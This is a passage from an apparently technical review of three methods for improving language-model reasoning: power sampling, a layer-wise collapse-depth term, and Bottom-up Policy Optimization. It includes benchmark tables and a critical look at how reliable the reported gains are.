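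Power sampling differs from sampling at a low temperature. Suppose a model can write only three two-token answers: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model starts with "a" only 16% of the time, because "b" is the more likely first token. With power sampling, it starts with "a" 61% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely complete answer.

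It is infeasible to compute the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The sampler then picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The sampler is more likely to keep the new version if it has a higher probability than the old one, after correcting for how likely the model is to propose each version. After ten attempts, the model adds another block.

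Meng and colleagues keep this procedure but change the target to

$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y)^a \, e^{b D(y)}.$$

Here $D(y)$ is the answer's average collapse depth as a fraction of the number of layers, and $b$ is 5. Setting $b$ to zero gives ordinary power sampling. The depth term is meant to favour answers in which entropy falls late, since correct answers tend to have slightly greater collapse depth. Computing collapse depth made sampling 8.8% slower.

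The depth term is weak. Since $D$ lies between 0 and 1, the term can never outweigh a difference of more than 1.25 nats in the log-probability of a whole answer. Suppose power sampling solves a problem half the time, and right answers have a collapse depth 0.05 higher than wrong ones (1.4 layers in a 28-layer model). The depth term then multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28, and the success rate rises to 56%.

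Meng and colleagues argue that this weak preference compounds over many attempts. But if the algorithm runs long enough to reach its target distribution, the odds shift by the same factor of 1.28 however many attempts it makes. The effect can build up further only if the algorithm stops before reaching its target, for example if early blocks chosen for their depth stay in place as the answer grows.

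### Results with and without the depth term

The table compares the two settings of $b$ with Power-SMC, another sampler that aims at the likelihood-only target, and with models trained by GRPO on mathematics. Scores are in percent:

| Model | Test | Power sampling ($b=0$) | Power-SMC | With depth term ($b=5$) | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 70.6 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| | DeepMind500 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
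| | HumanEval (programming) | 62.2 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA (science) | 31.8 | 35.1 | 39.3 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| | DeepMind500 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| | HumanEval | 57.3 | 61.2 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 38.9 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 42.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| | DeepMind500 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 35.2 |
| | HumanEval | 47.0 | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
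| | GPQA | 34.5 | 38.6 | 39.2 | 33.3 |

The depth term improves on $b=0$ in all 12 rows, by a median of about 4 points. The method scores 1.2 to 2.5 points below GRPO on the two mathematics tests and 2.7 to 5.9 points above it on GPQA. On HumanEval, it scores well above GRPO for the two Qwen models but slightly below it for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

Power-SMC achieves much of this improvement without using any intermediate layer. The median gain over Power-SMC is only 0.9 points. The largest gain over $b=0$ is 14.7 points, on HumanEval, but the corresponding gain over Power-SMC is 0.8 points, or about one of the test's 164 problems. Power-SMC also beats GRPO in four of the six rows for HumanEval and GPQA, so the lead over GRPO outside mathematics does not depend on depth alone.

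Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also improve power sampling, using the entropy of the next-token predictions to decide where to rewrite an answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA. These scores are within a point of those with the depth term, and the method runs up to 12.6 times as fast as ordinary power sampling.

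The tests are also small. A single run has a standard error of about 2 points on MATH500 and 3.5 to 4 on GPQA and HumanEval, and Meng and colleagues do not report how scores vary between runs. They claim only that the gains are all in the same direction, and acknowledge that the 12 rows are not independent because the rows share models and tests.

Some of the baseline scores may come from Karan and Du's earlier paper rather than from new runs. For the two Qwen models, all 24 scores for base decoding, low temperature, power sampling and GRPO on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA match that paper's to three decimal places. Meng and colleagues write that they trained their own GRPO models and used the same test setup for every method. But half of the 24 scores involve random sampling, and independent runs would be very unlikely to reproduce them exactly. If the scores do come from the earlier paper,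 differences in setup could explain part of the gains for these two models.

Karan and Du did not test DeepSeek-Math-7B, so its gains of 2.9 to 5.1 points over $b=0$ avoid this problem. But these gains do not fit well with the explanation from Meng and colleagues, who expect the largest gains in models where post-training delays the fall in entropy most. They describe DeepSeek-Math-7B, which has the smallest delay, as showing almost no gain, but its average gain over $b=0$ is 4.1 points, compared with 3.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

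### Which layers does the depth term need?

The best evidence for the depth signal comes from changing the layers used to compute it. The first two score columns are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the last is for DeepSeek-Math-7B:

| Layers used | MATH500 | GPQA | DeepMind500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($b=0$) | 74.8 | 38.9 | 30.7 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 72.8 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| 1, 4, 8, 12 | 74.6 | 40.3 | 30.6 |
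| 4, 8, 12, 16 | 75.9 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| 12, 16, 20, 24 | 76.5 | 42.4 | 33.4 |
| 16, 20, 24, 28 | 76.6 | 42.6 | 33.4 |
| All | 77.1 | 42.6 | 33.9 |

Every row except the first uses the same sampler and the same weight $b$, so adding an arbitrary term to the target is not enough to improve accuracy. Scores are higher with layers closer to the output, and the version with layers 12 to 24 improves accuracy without using the last layer.

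Meng and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in the depth profile. But that signal may come from information that the output also contains, since the late layers are close to the output and collapse depth partly reflects the final entropy. They compare their full sampler with a method that picks one of 16 finished answers by final-layer entropy, so the two methods differ in how they search as well as in which layers they use. Using a final-entropy score in the same sampler would separate these factors.

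The performance gap between the method and reinforcement learning also depends on the model and on how well the training worked. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested power sampling without a depth term on newer base models, with eight seeds. On MATH500, it beat ordinary sampling by 2.35 to 3.50 points. With the base version of Qwen3-4B, power sampling reached 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for GRPO training. On AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The depth term might help there, but Meng and colleagues did not test it on such problems.

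### Bottom-up Policy Optimization

The third method changes the model's weights. In Bottom-up Policy Optimization (BuPO), Tan, Wang and colleagues begin reinforcement learning at an intermediate layer. The model samples answers from its final distribution as usual, and each answer gets the same advantage $A$ as in GRPO. But the update changes the probability of the sampled tokens at layer $\ell$:

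$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 0.8, 1.2)\,A\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\ell(y_t)}{p_\ell^{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}.$$

Here $p_\ell$ comes from the raw readout, $p_\ell^{\mathrm{old}}$ is its value before the update, and $\mathrm{clip}$ keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. GRPO uses the same formula with the final distribution. Training maximises $J_\ell$ for the first $s$ steps and then switches to GRPO:

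$$J = \begin{cases} J_\ell & \text{up to step } s, \\ J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} & \text{after step } s. \end{cases}$$

During the first phase, only the layers up to $\ell$ and the unembedding change, because the later layers do not affect $p_\ell$. For Qwen3-4B, the group used layer 6 of 36 and set $s$ to 30, out of 300 steps in total. The length of this phase is critical. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics tests:

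| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.44% |
| GRPO only | 55.08% |
| 30 steps on layer 6, then GRPO | 58.51% |
| 50 steps on layer 6, then GRPO | 42.11% |
| 70 steps on layer 6, then GRPO | 9.89% |

Training for 50 steps instead of 30 leaves the model worse than it was before training. If the group chose 30 steps by comparing scores on these same tests, the gain of 3.43 points is somewhat too high.

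The raw readout may help explain the damage. Ordinary GRPO barely changes positions where the model is already nearly certain. But the raw distribution at layer 6 is so flat that almost every token has a tiny probability. Nearly every position then gets a full-strength update, including word endings and other tokens that the last layer already predicts well. This is a conjecture, but it fits the group's observation that perplexity got worse when training on layer 6 went on too long.

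Early in this training, the hidden vectors at layer 6 became more similar to those of the last layer. Tan, Wang and colleagues interpret this as lower layers learning high-level reasoning features sooner. Some increase is to be expected, though, because the objective trains layer 6 to favour the same rewarded tokens that the last layer produces.

### How reliable is BuPO's gain?

BuPO had a higher average score than GRPO on all four models in the main comparison, by 3.43 points on Qwen3-4B, 2.13 on Qwen3-8B, 1.01 on OctoThinker-3B and 3.68 on OctoThinker-8B. The OctoThinker models are Llama models with extra pretraining. BuPO also had a higher pass@k than GRPO at almost every $k$ up to 256, so the gain in single-attempt accuracy did not come with a loss of variety in its answers.

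The group repeated BuPO and GRPO with three random seeds, so BuPO is better tested against chance than the other two newer methods. Its average gains across seeds were 3.77, 2.53, 1.95 and 3.62 points. On Qwen3-4B, BuPO's standard deviation was below 0.7 points on every test, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.95-point gain for OctoThinker-3B is doubtful, because BuPO's score on the 2025 AIME is 3.86% in the repeated runs but 0.42% in the main comparison. With the lower score, the average gain would be about 1.1 points.

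On seven other tests of mathematics, general reasoning and programming, BuPO beat GRPO by an average of 1.83 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.62 on Qwen3-8B. The method works, at least with the right number of early steps, but these gains don't establish that it works for the reason the group gives.

### Does entropy identify the right layer to train?

Tan, Wang and colleagues choose the layer by its entropy changes. They take the last layer in which the feed-forward module raises entropy, which they interpret as the end of the model's exploration. They compared this choice with two other layers in each model:

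| Model | GRPO only | Chosen layer | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.08 | Layer 6: 58.51 | Layer 26: 57.98; layer 35: 58.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.23 | Layer 6: 66.36 | Layer 21: 53.56; layer 35: 60.66 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 18.58 | Layer 26: 19.59 | Layer 16: 6.89; layer 6: 4.43 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.11 | Layer 30: 27.79 | Layer 16: 4.03; layer 6: 4.27 |

The layer chosen by the rule ranked first of the three in all four models, which a random choice would achieve once in 81 times. The rule is useful in practice because a wrong choice can ruin three of the four models, and finding the layer took only about three and a half minutes for Qwen3-4B.

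On Qwen3-4B, however, the choice of layer makes little difference, since choosing any of the three beats GRPO by about 3 points. In the OctoThinker models, the chosen layer is close to the end of the network, so the training is hardly "bottom-up". The sign of these entropy changes also depends partly on the length of the module's output vector, so the rule could pick good layers without measuring exploration.

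Adding the final normalisation to the readout lowered BuPO's average from 58.51% to 56.79% on Qwen3-4B and from 66.36% to 63.96% on Qwen3-8B. This halved the gain over GRPO on the smaller model and eliminated it on the larger one. The normalised readout is the better estimate of a layer's next-token prediction, so if BuPO worked by improving early predictions, normalisation should not remove so much of the benefit. With the raw readout, training can also change a token's probability by changing the length of the hidden vector, which may affect later layers in other ways.

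The group also tested whether ordinary GRPO could achieve the same gain by treating the layers differently. One version froze all layers up to the chosen one. The other trained all layers but reduced the learning rate above the chosen layer to a tenth:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.08 | 18.58 |
| GRPO, lower layers frozen | 55.65 | 17.70 |
| GRPO, slower learning above the chosen layer | 58.12 | 17.95 |
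| BuPO | 58.51 | 19.59 |

On Qwen3-4B, training the layers above layer 6 more slowly gains 3.04 points, compared with 3.43 for BuPO, without decoding any intermediate distribution. The 0.39-point difference is too small to attribute to BuPO's objective without repeated runs of both versions. Slower learning did not help on OctoThinker-3B, but it affected only the last layer or two because the chosen layer is so near the end. Most of BuPO's gain on Qwen3-4B could therefore come from training the lower layers more than the upper ones, whatever their entropy. The same comparison on Qwen3-8B, where the choice of layer makes a large difference, would be a stronger test.
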